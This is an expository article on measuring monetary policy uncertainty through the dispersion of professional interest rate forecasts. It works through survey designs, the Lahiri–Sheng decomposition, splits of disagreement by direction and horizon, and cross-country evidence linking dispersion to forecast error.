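# Dispersion of interest rate forecasts as a measure of monetary policy uncertainty

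## How dispersion is measured and how it differs from uncertainty

A policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets to steer inflation and employment. In the United States it is the federal funds rate. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), announces a target range for this rate that is a quarter of a percentage point wide. The Bank of England sets Bank Rate. The European Central Bank (ECB) mainly uses its deposit facility rate, the interest it pays banks on overnight deposits. Mortgage rates, bond yields and exchange rates depend partly on what people expect the policy rate to be in the future, so banks, fund managers and research institutes employ economists to forecast it.

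Uncertainty about policy rates contributes to the volatility of all financial assets and may alter how monetary policy affects the economy, according to *The return of monetary policy uncertainty* (2024), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank owned by central banks. Nobody can observe this uncertainty directly, so economists, central banks and investors use the dispersion of survey forecasts on a given date, also called disagreement, as a proxy. The usual measure of dispersion is the standard deviation across forecasters, which is easy to compute and goes back to 1989 for the largest economies. But dispersion measures how much forecasters differ from one another, not how unsure each one is about their own forecast, and either can change without the other.

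### What the surveys ask

The longest international record comes from Consensus Economics, a London firm that polls banks and research institutes every month. It now covers more than 1,000 economists and keeps their individual forecasts, according to the firm's *The global benchmark for consensus economic forecasts*. For interest rates, the firm collects point forecasts (single numbers without a range or probabilities) roughly three and twelve months ahead. Most are for three-month market rates rather than the policy rate itself, but the BIS uses them because yields on short-term government debt follow the policy rate closely.

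The US pages of Consensus Economics' *Consensus Forecasts* (2019), which is sold by subscription, list 28 forecasters by name. In the survey dated 14 October 2019, 23 of them forecast the three-month Treasury bill rate at the end of October 2020. The mean forecast was 1.6%, the highest 2.2% (Goldman Sachs), the lowest 1.1% (Georgia State University), and the reported standard deviation 0.2 percentage points. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* provide individual forecasts of the same bill rate, as a quarterly average, from its Survey of Professional Forecasters, and ready-made measures of their dispersion, for free.

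*Blue Chip Financial Forecasts*, a monthly newsletter published by Wolters Kluwer, reports forecasts of the federal funds rate itself, averaged over each quarter. In January 2022, the consensus forecast rose from 0.1% for the first quarter of that year to 1.1% for the second quarter of 2023 (*Blue Chip Financial Forecasts*, 2022). Quarterly averaging blurs timing a little, because a forecaster who expects a quarter-point rise halfway through a quarter raises that quarter's forecast by only 12.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Twice a year, the newsletter adds a long-range survey that shows the spread of forecasts by averaging the ten highest answers and the ten lowest. For 2026, these averages were 3.7% and 3.1%, and the consensus was 3.4% (*Blue Chip Financial Forecasts*, 2025).

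Central banks also run their own surveys. For years the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed primary dealers (the banks that trade directly with it) and investors separately, but it has since merged the two surveys. In July 2026, 63 of 65 firms answered the New York Fed's *Survey of Market Expectations* (2026). Each firm gave the most likely federal funds rate after each of the next seven meetings, then by quarter and year out to 2030, and an estimate for the longer run. For a few dates, firms also gave a probability for each range of possible rates, known as a density forecast. The New York Fed publishes the median, the 25th and 75th percentiles and the average probabilities, but no standard deviation. The Bank of England's survey has almost the same design and received 78 replies in July 2026 (*Market Participants Survey results*, 2026).

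The euro area survey defines the requested forecast less clearly. For July 2026, the ECB (2026) reported the answers of 70 analysts and described them as modal, meaning most likely. But in its September questionnaire, the ECB (2026) asked only for "interest rate expectations", without saying whether respondents should give the most likely rate or an average over the possible rates. Some of the measured dispersion may therefore come from respondents interpreting the question differently.

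Reuters polls economists before central bank meetings and reports many of the results as head counts. In October 2025, RTÉ reported that 63 of 88 economists expected the ECB to hold its rate for the rest of the year and 45 of 79 expected no change by the end of 2026. By March 2026, with war in the Gulf pushing up energy prices, more than a third forecast at least one rise that year, according to Reuters' *ECB still set to hold interest rates through 2026, most economists say* (2026). This is the share of economists who forecast a rise, not the probability of one. It would be the same whether the remaining economists thought a rise almost impossible or nearly as likely as not.

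In the Federal Reserve's dot plot, each policymaker anonymously marks the policy rate he or she thinks appropriate at the end of this year and the next few, and in the longer run. A bank commentary on Action Forex warns against reading the dots as ordinary forecasts, because policymakers' projections are part of setting policy, while private forecasters respond to it. Two policymakers' dots can differ because they expect different inflation or because they would react differently to the same inflation. News reports usually give only the median. Before the March 2026 meeting, for example, the financial news service MNI (2026) noted that the latest plot showed one cut for the year. Several of the firms that answered the New York Fed's survey in July thought the Federal Reserve might stop publishing the median, or the projections altogether.

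### The most likely rate and the average rate

A forecaster's most likely rate can differ from the probability-weighted average of all the rates they think possible. Boyle, Crump and colleagues (2014) drew this distinction between the New York Fed's surveys and market prices in *Survey Measures of Expectations for the Policy Rate*. Survey respondents give the path they think most likely, while prices of interest rate futures reflect a probability-weighted average over many paths, plus a risk premium, the extra return investors want for bearing risk.

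Asking only for the most likely rate can hide much of respondents' uncertainty, as the July 2026 answers show. For the September meeting, the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile in the New York Fed's results were all 3.63%, the midpoint of the range then in force. At least half the panel gave the same answer, and the interquartile range was zero. Yet the same respondents put an average probability of 61% on no change, 34% on a higher rate and 4% on a lower one. Using the midpoint of each range, the probability-weighted average was about 3.71%. In the Bank of England's results, all three percentiles for September were 3.75%, but the average probability of a rise to 4.00% was 24.7%. One year ahead, the median of the most likely rates was 3.50%, whereas the averaged probabilities centred on about 3.7%.

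Reporting the most likely rate instead of the average expectation affects the dispersion of forecasts as well as their centre. Suppose two forecasters think that a quarter-point rise and no change are the only possible outcomes. One gives the rise a 49% chance and the other 51%. Their average expectations differ by half a basis point, but their most likely rates differ by 25. If the chances are instead 5% and 45%, the averages differ by 10 basis points, but both forecasters report no change. Dispersion of most likely rates can therefore jump when forecasters' views barely change, and stay at zero when their views change considerably.

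Shifts of that second kind do happen. In *How Do Survey- and Market-Based Expectations of the Policy Rate Differ?*, Brodsky, Del Negro and colleagues (2016) studied a period when market prices implied a much lower rate path than respondents to the New York Fed's survey gave. The gap narrowed considerably between December 2015 and January 2016, and they attribute most of the narrowing to respondents putting more weight on low rates. Analysts need the probability questions to detect such a change reliably.

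### The standard deviation and its alternatives

Let fᵢ be the point forecast of forecaster i, N the number of forecasters and m the mean of their forecasts. Dispersion d is

d = √[ (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − m)² ]

If five forecasters predict interest rates of 3.75, 4.00, 4.00, 4.25 and 4.50%, the mean forecast is 4.10%. The distances from the mean are −0.35, −0.10, −0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, and their squares add up to 0.325. Dividing by the number of forecasts, N = 5, gives 0.065, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.25 percentage points. Many statistical programs divide by N − 1 instead, which would give 0.29 here. With 25 forecasters the two versions differ by about 2%. All calculations below divide by N.

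Squaring gives distant answers a heavy weight. If the highest forecaster says 6.00 instead of 4.50 and nobody else moves, the standard deviation more than triples:

| Forecasts (%) | Mean | Standard deviation | 75th minus 25th percentile | 90th minus 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75, 4.00, 4.00, 4.25, 4.50 | 4.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3.75, 4.00, 4.00, 4.25, 6.00 | 4.40 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 1.45 |

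The percentiles follow the Bank of England's rule, which ranks the answers and interpolates where a percentile falls between two of them. With five answers, the 25th percentile is the second lowest and the 75th the second highest, so the outlier has no effect on the interquartile range. It does affect the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile in a panel this small. Among 50 forecasters, one extreme answer would hardly change that wider range. A group of six or seven would change it, but could still leave the interquartile range unaffected.

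Which statistic is better depends on the reason for the outlier. A forecast of 6.00 may be a typing error or an outdated number, or it may come from the one economist who takes seriously an inflation scenario that the others have set aside. The interquartile range excludes the forecast in all three cases. Where the individual answers are available, it seems best to compute both statistics and, if the results differ, check which forecasters account for the difference.

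Central banks mostly move in quarter-point steps, so forecasts of the policy rate cluster on a few values, and the interquartile range can jump when only a few forecasters change their minds. If a share p of a large panel expects one quarter-point rise and the rest expect no change, the interquartile range is zero when p is 24% and 0.25 points when p is 26%. The standard deviation is 0.25 × √[p(1 − p)], which changes smoothly with p and never exceeds 0.125 points. Over the same interval it rises only from 0.107 to 0.110. A central bank that publishes only quartiles will therefore report long periods of apparent agreement interrupted by sudden jumps in measured dispersion.

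Publishers also round their statistics, which can hide differences in dispersion. In its October 2019 issue, Consensus Economics printed a standard deviation of 0.2 for the bill rate at both the end of January 2020 and the end of October 2020. Recalculating from the 23 individual answers gives about 0.15 and 0.25, so dispersion was about two thirds larger at the longer horizon.

Finally, the panel's membership changes. In *Survey Expectations in G7-Countries*, Dovern and Weisser (2007) found that some institutions left the Consensus Economics panels between 1989 and 2006 through bankruptcy or merger, while others joined. They counted 56 US forecasters with at least ten observations, but an average month had only 26. Italy averaged fewer than 14. In panels that small, one departure can noticeably change the dispersion. If the forecaster at 4.50 drops out of the first row of the table, the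 standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.18 although nobody has changed a forecast. Comparing only the forecasters who answered both surveys removes this effect but shrinks the sample.

The set of respondents can also change across horizons within one survey. The New York Fed had 63 answers for the end of 2027 and 56 for the start of 2028, and the seven firms that stopped may not have been typical. Respondents may also answer at different times. Consensus Economics collected its answers over two weeks, according to Dovern and Weisser, so if an inflation report came out in the middle, some of the measured disagreement would arise because only some respondents had seen it.

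### Dispersion, individual uncertainty and forecast error

Dispersion measures how much different people's point forecasts differ, so even a perfect measure of it would not show how unsure each forecaster is. *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, by Binder, McElroy and Sheng, defines uncertainty as the spread of one person's probability distribution, measured by the variance of that person's density forecast. Forecast error is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, so nobody knows it until the outcome occurs.

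If ten forecasters all predict 4.00%, but each thinks anything between 2% and 6% is about equally likely, dispersion is zero even though individual uncertainty is very large. Their forecast errors will also be zero if the rate happens to be 4.00%. If five forecasters are instead certain of 3.50% and five are certain of 4.50%, dispersion is half a point and individual uncertainty is zero, although at least five of them must be wrong. Real panels fall somewhere between these two cases, and the standard deviation of the point forecasts does not show where.

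Density forecasts from individual respondents would separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people, but surveys mostly don't collect them for every date or publish them individually. The central banks release distributions averaged across respondents. The variance of an averaged distribution equals the average individual variance, which reflects each person's uncertainty, plus the variance of the individual means, which reflects disagreement. The Bank of England's averaged distribution for July 2027 has a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points, which is therefore an upper limit on the typical respondent's own uncertainty about Bank Rate, not an estimate of it.

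Consensus Economics asks forecasters for probabilities only occasionally. When it does, according to its *Economic forecast probabilities*, it sets the width of the ranges to match the standard deviation of the point forecasts and describes the variables with wide ranges as the most uncertain. The design of the question therefore equates dispersion with uncertainty.

### From dispersion to uncertainty: the Lahiri–Sheng identity

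The economists Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng worked out in 2010 exactly what dispersion leaves out. Let r be the policy rate that eventually prevails. Split each forecaster's error into two parts:

r − fᵢ = λ + εᵢ

Here λ is the part common to all forecasters. It comes from common shocks, which are events after the survey that none of them foresaw, such as a pandemic or a war. The individual part εᵢ comes from forecaster i's own model, information and judgement. Suppose that both parts are zero on average, that λ is unrelated to the εᵢ, and that the εᵢ are unrelated to each other.

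The uncertainty facing forecaster i is the variance of the error. Since the two parts are unrelated, their variances add up:

Uᵢ = Var(λ) + Var(εᵢ)

Averaging over the panel leaves the first term alone, because it is the same for everybody:

U = Var(λ) + average of Var(εᵢ)

Now look at dispersion. Rearranging the first equation gives fᵢ = r − λ − εᵢ. Subtract the panel mean, and both r and λ disappear, because they are in every forecast equally:

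fᵢ − m = −(εᵢ − average of ε)

Dispersion therefore depends only on the individual parts. Squaring these gaps and averaging them gives d², whose expected value is (1 − 1/N) times the average of Var(εᵢ). The missing 1/N arises because each forecaster's own error has pulled the panel mean slightly towards it. In a panel of 25 it amounts to 4%, small enough to ignore. Substituting d² into the formula for U gives the result:

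U ≈ Var(λ) + d²

Average uncertainty, U, is the variance of common shocks plus dispersion squared. If dispersion is 0.20 percentage points and the common variance is 0.25, then U = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, and its square root, total uncertainty in percentage points, is 0.54. If the threat of an energy crisis raised the common variance to 1.00, U would rise to 1.04 and total uncertainty would nearly double to 1.02 points, while dispersion would stay at 0.20.

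Dispersion is thus a good guide to changes in uncertainty if the common variance is steady or small, or if it tends to rise and fall with dispersion. Economists have tested whether this holds across countries. Dispersion is probably less reliable at long horizons, because more unforeseen events can occur in two years than in one. In Dovern and Weisser's figures, the typical error (root mean squared error) of the average US short-term rate forecast was 0.70 points at 12 months and 1.70 at 24.

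Dovern and Weisser cite research on the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan that found forecasters herding towards the mean forecast. Herding shrinks d without making anyone better informed. They also cite evidence that concern for reputation leads some forecasters to publish more extreme predictions than they believe, which increases d. I would not want to guess the net effect, so it is safer to treat d² as a rough measure of the individual part.

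The derivation also requires point forecasts to be averages, but central bank surveys collect most likely rates, which fit it imperfectly. And it equates a forecaster's uncertainty with the actual variance of his or her errors, which is larger than the uncertainty an overconfident forecaster feels.

The harder problem in practice is that Var(λ) can't be observed when the survey comes out. An analyst has to estimate it, usually from past errors of the average forecast, in which individual mistakes largely cancel. For the US bill rate forecasts of October 2019, the recomputed dispersion was 0.25 points at the 12-month horizon. Using the 0.70 points from 1989 to 2006 as a rough estimate of the common part, total uncertainty comes to √(0.49 + 0.06), or about 0.74 points, three times the dispersion. The average forecast missed by more than that. The Federal Reserve cut its rate almost to zero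 in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, and the bill rate ended October near 0.1%, a full point below the lowest of the 23 forecasts.

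## Separating disagreement about direction, pace and end point

Dispersion measures how far apart forecasts are, but not what the forecasters disagree about. Suppose the policy rate is 4.00% today and a survey asks for the rate in a year's time. In panel A, half the forecasters answer 3.50% and half 4.50%. In panel B, half answer 4.25% and half 5.25%. The standard deviation is 0.50 percentage points in both panels. The forecasters in panel A disagree about direction (whether the rate will rise or fall), while those in panel B all expect a rise and disagree only about its size.

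Dispersion can be lower even when the disagreement is more basic. In panel C, half the forecasters expect 3.75% and half expect 4.25%. Dispersion is 0.25 points, half as much as in panel B, although only the forecasters in panel C disagree about direction. A bond investor stands to lose more from the one-point gap in panel B, but a central bank that wants to know whether people have understood its intentions should probably worry more about panel C.

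### Splitting the variance by direction

With the individual answers, an analyst can work out how much of the dispersion comes from disagreement about direction. Sort the forecasters into three groups: those who expect a higher rate than today's, the same rate, or a lower one. Let p_g be the share of forecasters in group g, m_g the group's mean forecast, d_g the dispersion within the group, and m the mean of the whole panel. The law of total variance then splits the square of dispersion into two parts:

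d² = Σ p_g (m_g − m)² + Σ p_g d_g²

The first sum is the variance between the groups and the second is the average variance within them. In panel A, the two group means are half a point above and below 4.00, so the variance between groups is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. The members of each group agree, so the variance within groups is zero. Panel B has only one group, whose mean is also the panel's mean, so the variance between groups is zero and the whole variance of 0.25 is within the group.

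| Panel | Forecasts (%) | Dispersion | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Up / hold / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | half 3.50, half 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 |
| B | half 4.25, half 5.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| C | half 3.75, half 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 50 / 0 / 50 |
| D | 80% at 4.00, 20% at 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 / 80 / 20 |
| E | 20% at 3.75, 40% at 4.00, 20% at 4.25, 20% at 4.75 | 0.34 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 40 / 40 / 20 |

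Real panels are more like panel E, where nearly four fifths of the variance lies between the groups and the rest comes from forecasters who expect a rise but disagree about its size.

The variance between groups still mixes direction with magnitude, the total change that forecasters expect. With only two groups, it equals p(1 − p) times the square of the gap between their means, where p is the share of either group. Panels A and C have the same shares, but the gap is twice as wide in panel A, so the variance between groups is four times as large. In panel D, a fifth of the forecasters expect a deep cut and the rest expect no change. The variance between groups is 0.16 × 1.25² = 0.25, the same as in panel A, even though a large majority of panel D agrees. It therefore makes sense to report the shares forecasting a rise, a hold and a cut beside the variance split. The shares alone are not enough,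 because they are identical in panels A and C.

It can be hard to tell which forecasters expect a hold, because Consensus Economics collects forecasts of market rates. A forecaster who expects no change in policy may well answer 3.95% or 4.05%. One reasonable rule is to count any answer within an eighth of a percentage point of the current market rate as a hold. The cut-off is arbitrary, and moving it shifts variance from one part to the other without changing the total.

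The choice of groups can also affect the impression a description gives. In the Federal Reserve's June 2026 dot plot, nine of the 18 dots for the end of the year lay above the current range, eight within it and one below, as Saphir (2026) reported in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*. Kevin Warsh, the new chairman, described this as an even split between those who saw a need for a rise and those who wanted a hold or a cut. The count was right, but only one of the nine policymakers in the second group favoured a cut.

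### Pace, start date and terminal rate

Forecasters who agree on direction may still disagree about when the rises begin, how fast they come and where they stop. Forecasts for several horizons can help to separate these. In each of the following cases the policy rate starts at 4.00% and the panel divides into two equal halves:

- **Pace:** half expect rises of 50 basis points a quarter and half expect 25, and all expect the rises to stop at 5.00%.
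- **Start date:** all expect rises of 25 basis points a quarter up to 5.00%, but half expect the first one this quarter and half expect it two quarters later.
- **Terminal rate:** all expect rises of 25 basis points a quarter, starting now, but half expect them to stop at 4.50% and half at 5.50%.

| Dispersion after | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
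| Pace | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start date | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal rate | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Disagreement about pace or start date produces early dispersion that fades as the slower path catches up. Disagreement about the terminal rate produces dispersion only once half of the panel expects the rises to stop, but that dispersion lasts. A survey of six-month forecasts alone would give the same 0.25 for pace and start date. A survey of twelve-month forecasts alone would give 0.25 for start date and terminal rate, and would miss the disagreement about pace.

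The start-date case also complicates the split by direction. At six months, half the panel forecasts 4.00% and half 4.50%, so all of the variance lies between a hold group and an up group. At twelve months, everyone forecasts a higher rate than today's, so the same dispersion lies entirely within the up group, even though no forecaster has changed their view. A disagreement about direction at a short horizon may therefore be a disagreement about timing. Near a turning point, the split can also hide a disagreement about direction, because someone who expects a rise to 4.50% and then a return to 4.00% within the year counts as forecasting a hold at twelve months.

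Forecasts at three and twelve months, the two horizons that Consensus Economics offers, do not fully separate disagreement about direction, pace and end point. Suppose the late starters in the table expected the rate to stop at 4.50% instead of 5.00%. Every number up to twelve months would be the same, and the panel's additional disagreement about the terminal rate would appear only at later horizons. Disagreements can also cancel out. If half the panel expects rises of 50 basis points a quarter to 5.00% and half expects 25 basis points a quarter to 5.50%, everyone forecasts 5.00% at twelve months. Dispersion at that horizon is zero, although the panel disagrees about both the pace and the terminal rate.

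### What dispersion at different horizons looks like in practice

In real data, dispersion nearly always grows with the horizon. The San Francisco Fed's *The Evolution of Disagreement in the Dot Plot* (2023) measured the average distance of the dots from their median at the end of the current year, the next year and the year after, and found that it was almost always larger for the later years. The paper attributes this to how much more can happen over a longer period. Dispersion that rises with the horizon is therefore weak evidence of a dispute about the terminal rate. Whether it rises faster than usual is more informative.

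The same economists also combined the three horizons into a single index, a weighted average in which zero means complete agreement and one is the pre-pandemic average. The index makes it easy to compare years, but averaging removes the differences between horizons that could help separate disagreement about pace from disagreement about the terminal rate.

Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, used the pattern across horizons to study the causes of disagreement. Their data were Consensus Economics forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, not interest rates, for the years 1991 to 2008. They followed the forecasts for each calendar year from 24 months before its end to one month before. Because the target stays the same while the horizon shrinks, differences between calm and volatile years do not distort the comparison. Average dispersion was:

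| Horizon | GDP growth | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 months | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 months | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 month | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Forecasters might disagree because they have different information about the current state of the economy, or because they hold different beliefs about its long-run average (their priors). Differences in information matter less as the horizon lengthens, while differences in priors matter more. In a simple model, a fraction φ of any departure from the average remains after one month, and φʰ remains after h months. With values close to those that Patton and Timmermann estimated, less than a third remains after 24 months. If forecasters differed only in their information, their long-range forecasts should converge on the same average, but in the data they are furthest apart at long horizons.

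Patton and Timmermann's full model makes each forecast a weighted average:

forecast = ω × prior + (1 − ω) × forecast from current data

The weight ω on the prior is larger at long horizons, where current data are less informative. The model fits the growth forecasts well. Removing differences in information hardly worsens the fit, but removing differences in priors makes it much worse at all but the shortest horizons. This comparison is better evidence than the direct estimates of how much information differs, which are very imprecise. Forecasters also tended to keep their relative positions. Those in the most optimistic third on growth at horizons beyond a year had a 66% chance of being there again the following year, twice what would be expected by chance. The model does not explain the inflation forecasts well, because forecasters disagreed more at horizons under four months than it can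 account for.

By analogy, dispersion in policy rate forecasts two years ahead should mostly reflect different views of the long-run rate, while dispersion three months ahead should mostly reflect different expectations for the next few meetings. The analogy seems plausible but may not hold. A central bank can announce its intentions, which may reduce disagreement about rates at horizons where forecasters still disagree about growth. A year may also be too short for the long-run rate to dominate, especially in the middle of a run of rises or cuts.

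### Why each forecaster's whole path matters

Binder and colleagues point out that most research on disagreement uses a single horizon. Adding horizons helps, but publishing a separate dispersion for each one still doesn't show which forecasts came from the same forecaster. Suppose half of a panel forecasts 4.00% in six months and half 4.50%, and that for twelve months ahead half forecast 4.50% and half 5.00%. Dispersion is 0.25 at both horizons. All the forecasters could expect a half-point rise in the second half of the year, with the two groups staying half a point apart. Or those who said 4.50% for six months could expect the rate to stay there, while those who said 4.00% expect it to rise to 5.00%. The forecasts at each horizon are the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated one horizon at a time can distinguish them.

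The missing quantity is the covariance between the answers for the two horizons. If f₆ and f₁₂ are the forecasts for six and twelve months, and d₆ and d₁₂ their dispersions, the variance of the changes that forecasters expect between the two dates is

Var(f₁₂ − f₆) = d₆² + d₁₂² − 2 Cov(f₆, f₁₂)

Without the covariance, an analyst knows only that the standard deviation of the expected changes is at least the difference between the two dispersions and at most their sum. In this example, it could be anywhere from zero, if all forecasters expect the same half-point rise, to 0.50, if half expect no change and half expect a full-point rise.

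Published percentiles have the same weakness. In both versions, the 25th percentile rises from 4.00% to 4.50% and the 75th from 4.50% to 5.00%, but in the second version no forecaster expects either path. Percentiles also give only partial information about direction. If the 25th percentile is above today's rate, roughly three quarters of the panel or more expect a rise. But if both the 25th and the 75th equal today's rate, almost a quarter may expect a cut and almost a quarter a rise.

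The dot plot, which the Federal Reserve has published since January 2012, shows every policymaker's rate projection for each year but not which dots belong to the same person. The names become public only five years later, according to the San Francisco Fed. In the Federal Reserve's table of the dots for September 2020, all 17 policymakers marked 0.125% for the end of 2020 and of 2021, 16 did so for 2022, and 13 for 2023. One policymaker therefore wanted a higher rate by the end of 2022. If that person was also among the four with higher dots for 2023, three colleagues wanted a first rise in 2023. If that person instead wanted to reverse the rise by the end of 2023, four colleagues did. The first reading is much more likely, so the missing links matter little here. When the dots in every column are spread over six or seven values, there are too many possible combinations to match the dots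 by common sense.

The Federal Reserve's other summaries do not fill the gap. In October 2020, it was publishing histograms of the projections three weeks after each decision, and according to a Federal Reserve memo from that month, they added only marginally to the statistics already available. The histograms also treat each year separately. The central tendency, another published statistic, leaves out the three highest and three lowest projections for each year, according to the Federal Reserve's *SEP* (2017), a compilation of individual projections. For June 2026, that rule would remove the rate projection of the only policymaker who favoured a cut. The full range would include that projection but would not show that only one person wanted a cut.

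The problem disappears for older meetings. For example, the Federal Reserve has posted files of individual projections beside the transcripts of its 2018 meetings. Researchers can use such files to reconstruct what each policymaker had in mind, but the five-year delay is too long for investors trying to interpret a new dot plot.

In *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, Ahn and Farmer (2025) used linked answers from the Survey of Professional Forecasters to describe each person's expected path of inflation with two numbers. These are the level at which inflation settles and the slope, which is the gap between current inflation and that level. During the Great Recession and its aftermath, forecasters disagreed strongly about both, and the disagreement about the level lasted for several years. During the pandemic, disagreement about the level rose only moderately,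 while disagreement about the slope reached its highest point in the sample. Long-run forecasts were therefore better anchored during the pandemic, even though forecasters differed sharply about the next year or two.

The method would need some adjustment for policy rates. Everyone knows today's rate, so the level a forecaster predicts already determines the slope. To capture disagreement about pace, the method would also need a measure of how quickly each forecaster expects the rate to reach its final level.

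### Using other forecasts to find the reason

Even a complete set of rate paths would not show whether forecasters disagree about the economy or about how the central bank will respond to it. The same forecasters' forecasts of other variables can help to distinguish the two.

Herbst and Winkler (2019), in *The Factor Structure of Disagreement*, applied this idea to individual answers in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2017. For each forecaster and variable, they calculated the distance from the average forecast, and then looked for patterns across variables. In a standard economic model, three patterns are possible for the people who forecast higher interest rates than average:

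| They also forecast | The panel disagrees about |
|---|---|
| higher output and higher inflation | demand |
| lower output and higher inflation | supply |
| lower output and lower inflation | monetary policy itself |

In the last case, some forecasters expect tighter policy than the economy calls for, which would hold back both output and inflation.

Herbst and Winkler found one pattern that matched disagreement about supply and another that matched disagreement about demand, but none that matched disagreement about monetary policy, even when they allowed for three or four patterns instead of two. They also found that the dispersions of forecasts for output and for the three-month Treasury bill rate rise and fall together, but that individuals' output forecasts are much less closely linked to their bill rate forecasts. When both dispersions rise at once, this is therefore poor evidence that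 forecasters disagree about interest rates because they disagree about growth.

Forecasters could still disagree about monetary policy. The two patterns account for only about 20% of disagreement on average across the variables. In the 2021 version of the paper, Herbst and Winkler refer specifically to monetary policy shocks, which are departures from the central bank's usual rule. Their model assumes that all forecasters have the same rule in mind. If some forecasters think the central bank reacts more strongly to inflation than others do, they disagree about its reaction function, and much of that disagreement could be in the unexplained 80%.

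Crump, Davig and colleagues (2014) found in *Connecting "The Dots"* that FOMC members tended to disagree more about rates than primary dealers did, perhaps because the dealers were all trying to predict the same decision. The dot plot does not link each policymaker's rate path to their inflation and unemployment forecasts, so outsiders cannot check this directly at the time.

The San Francisco Fed ran an indirect test, comparing disagreement about rates with disagreement about the economy over time. Only disagreement about inflation had a statistically significant link with disagreement about rates, and disagreement about the economic outlook as a whole explained about a third of the variation in disagreement about rates. Much of the rest could reflect different views about how to respond to the same economy. But the researchers had to measure disagreement about the economy by the published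 range from the lowest to the highest forecast, which a single outlier can widen. Such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so disagreement about the outlook may well explain more than a third.

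## Do wider forecasts mean more uncertainty? Evidence from 33 countries

Most people who quote the dispersion of rate forecasts want to know how uncertain the policy rate is. Dispersion leaves out common shocks, but it can still be a good guide to uncertainty across countries, because these shocks tend to be large in the countries where forecasters disagree most.

In *Uncertainty and Dispersion in Professional Interest Rate Forecasts*, Cukierman and Lustenberger (2020) used Consensus Economics' monthly forecasts of short-term interest rates for 33 countries and of ten-year government bond yields for 23. The data start in October 1989 at the earliest and end in June 2017. For each country and forecast horizon, they measured dispersion as the standard deviation across forecasters, averaged over all surveys, and uncertainty as the root mean squared error of the average forecast.

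Across countries, the correlation between dispersion and error is 0.90 for short-term rates three months ahead and 0.87 twelve months ahead. For bond yields, it is 0.86 at three months and 0.59 at twelve. The short-rate figures leave out Argentina, Indonesia, Turkey and Venezuela, whose extreme values would make the correlations stronger.

Forecasters seem to disagree more in countries where interest rates are harder to predict, even after accounting for how much rates move. Larger movements could increase both disagreement and forecast errors. Cukierman and Lustenberger measured how much each country's rate varied over time. At the three-month horizon, this variability has a correlation of 0.56 with forecast errors and 0.47 with dispersion. Holding it constant lowers the correlation between dispersion and error only from 0.90 to 0.87.

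Here are the figures for seven of the countries, in percentage points:

| | Dispersion, 3 months | Error, 3 months | Dispersion, 12 months | Error, 12 months | Error ÷ dispersion, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 4.3 |
| Switzerland | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 3.8 |
| United States | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 1.45 | 3.6 |
| United Kingdom | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 2.5 |
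| Thailand | 0.54 | 2.19 | 0.70 | 3.55 | 5.1 |
| Brazil | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.84 | 3.26 | 3.9 |
| Turkey | 1.72 | 2.18 | 2.56 | 3.77 | 1.5 |

The dispersion of survey forecasts is useful to an investor comparing Brazil with Switzerland. At twelve months, both the dispersion and the forecast errors were about three times as large in Brazil.

### How noisier information can narrow the forecasts

Cukierman and Lustenberger explain the correlation with a model of how forecasters learn. Everyone knows today's rate, its long-run average and how quickly it tends to return to that average. This gives all forecasters the same starting point. The future rate will differ from it by a shock δ, with standard deviation σ. Each forecaster i receives a private hint about the shock, δ + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is noise with standard deviation τ. The best forecast gives the hint only partial weight:

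forecast = common starting point + w × (δ + ηᵢ), where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The noisier the hint, the smaller the weight w. In a large panel the noise cancels out of the average forecast, which leaves

dispersion = w × τ

error of the average forecast = (1 − w) × σ

Suppose that shocks have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The results for different amounts of noise are:

| Noise τ | Weight w | Dispersion | Error of the average forecast |
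|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

More noise makes the private hints differ more, but it also leads forecasters to rely on them less. Once the noise is larger than the shocks, the second effect is stronger, so adding noise brings the forecasts closer together. Dispersion is 0.4 in both the first and third rows, although the average forecast typically misses by 0.2 points in one and 0.8 in the other. Forecasters can therefore agree closely whether they know a great deal or very little.

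Larger shocks increase both dispersion and the error. If τ stays at 3 and σ rises from 1 to 1.5, w doubles to 0.2, dispersion doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 and the error rises from 0.9 to 1.2. Differences between countries in the size of shocks produce the positive correlation in the data, while differences in the quality of private information weaken it. Cukierman and Lustenberger argue that the size of shocks matters more, because in every country they studied the noise exceeds the shocks.

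That argument is weaker than it looks, because σ and τ are inferred from dispersion and error rather than observed. In the model, dispersion divided by error equals σ/τ, so finding that noise exceeds shocks in all 33 countries is just another way of saying that errors exceed dispersion in all of them.

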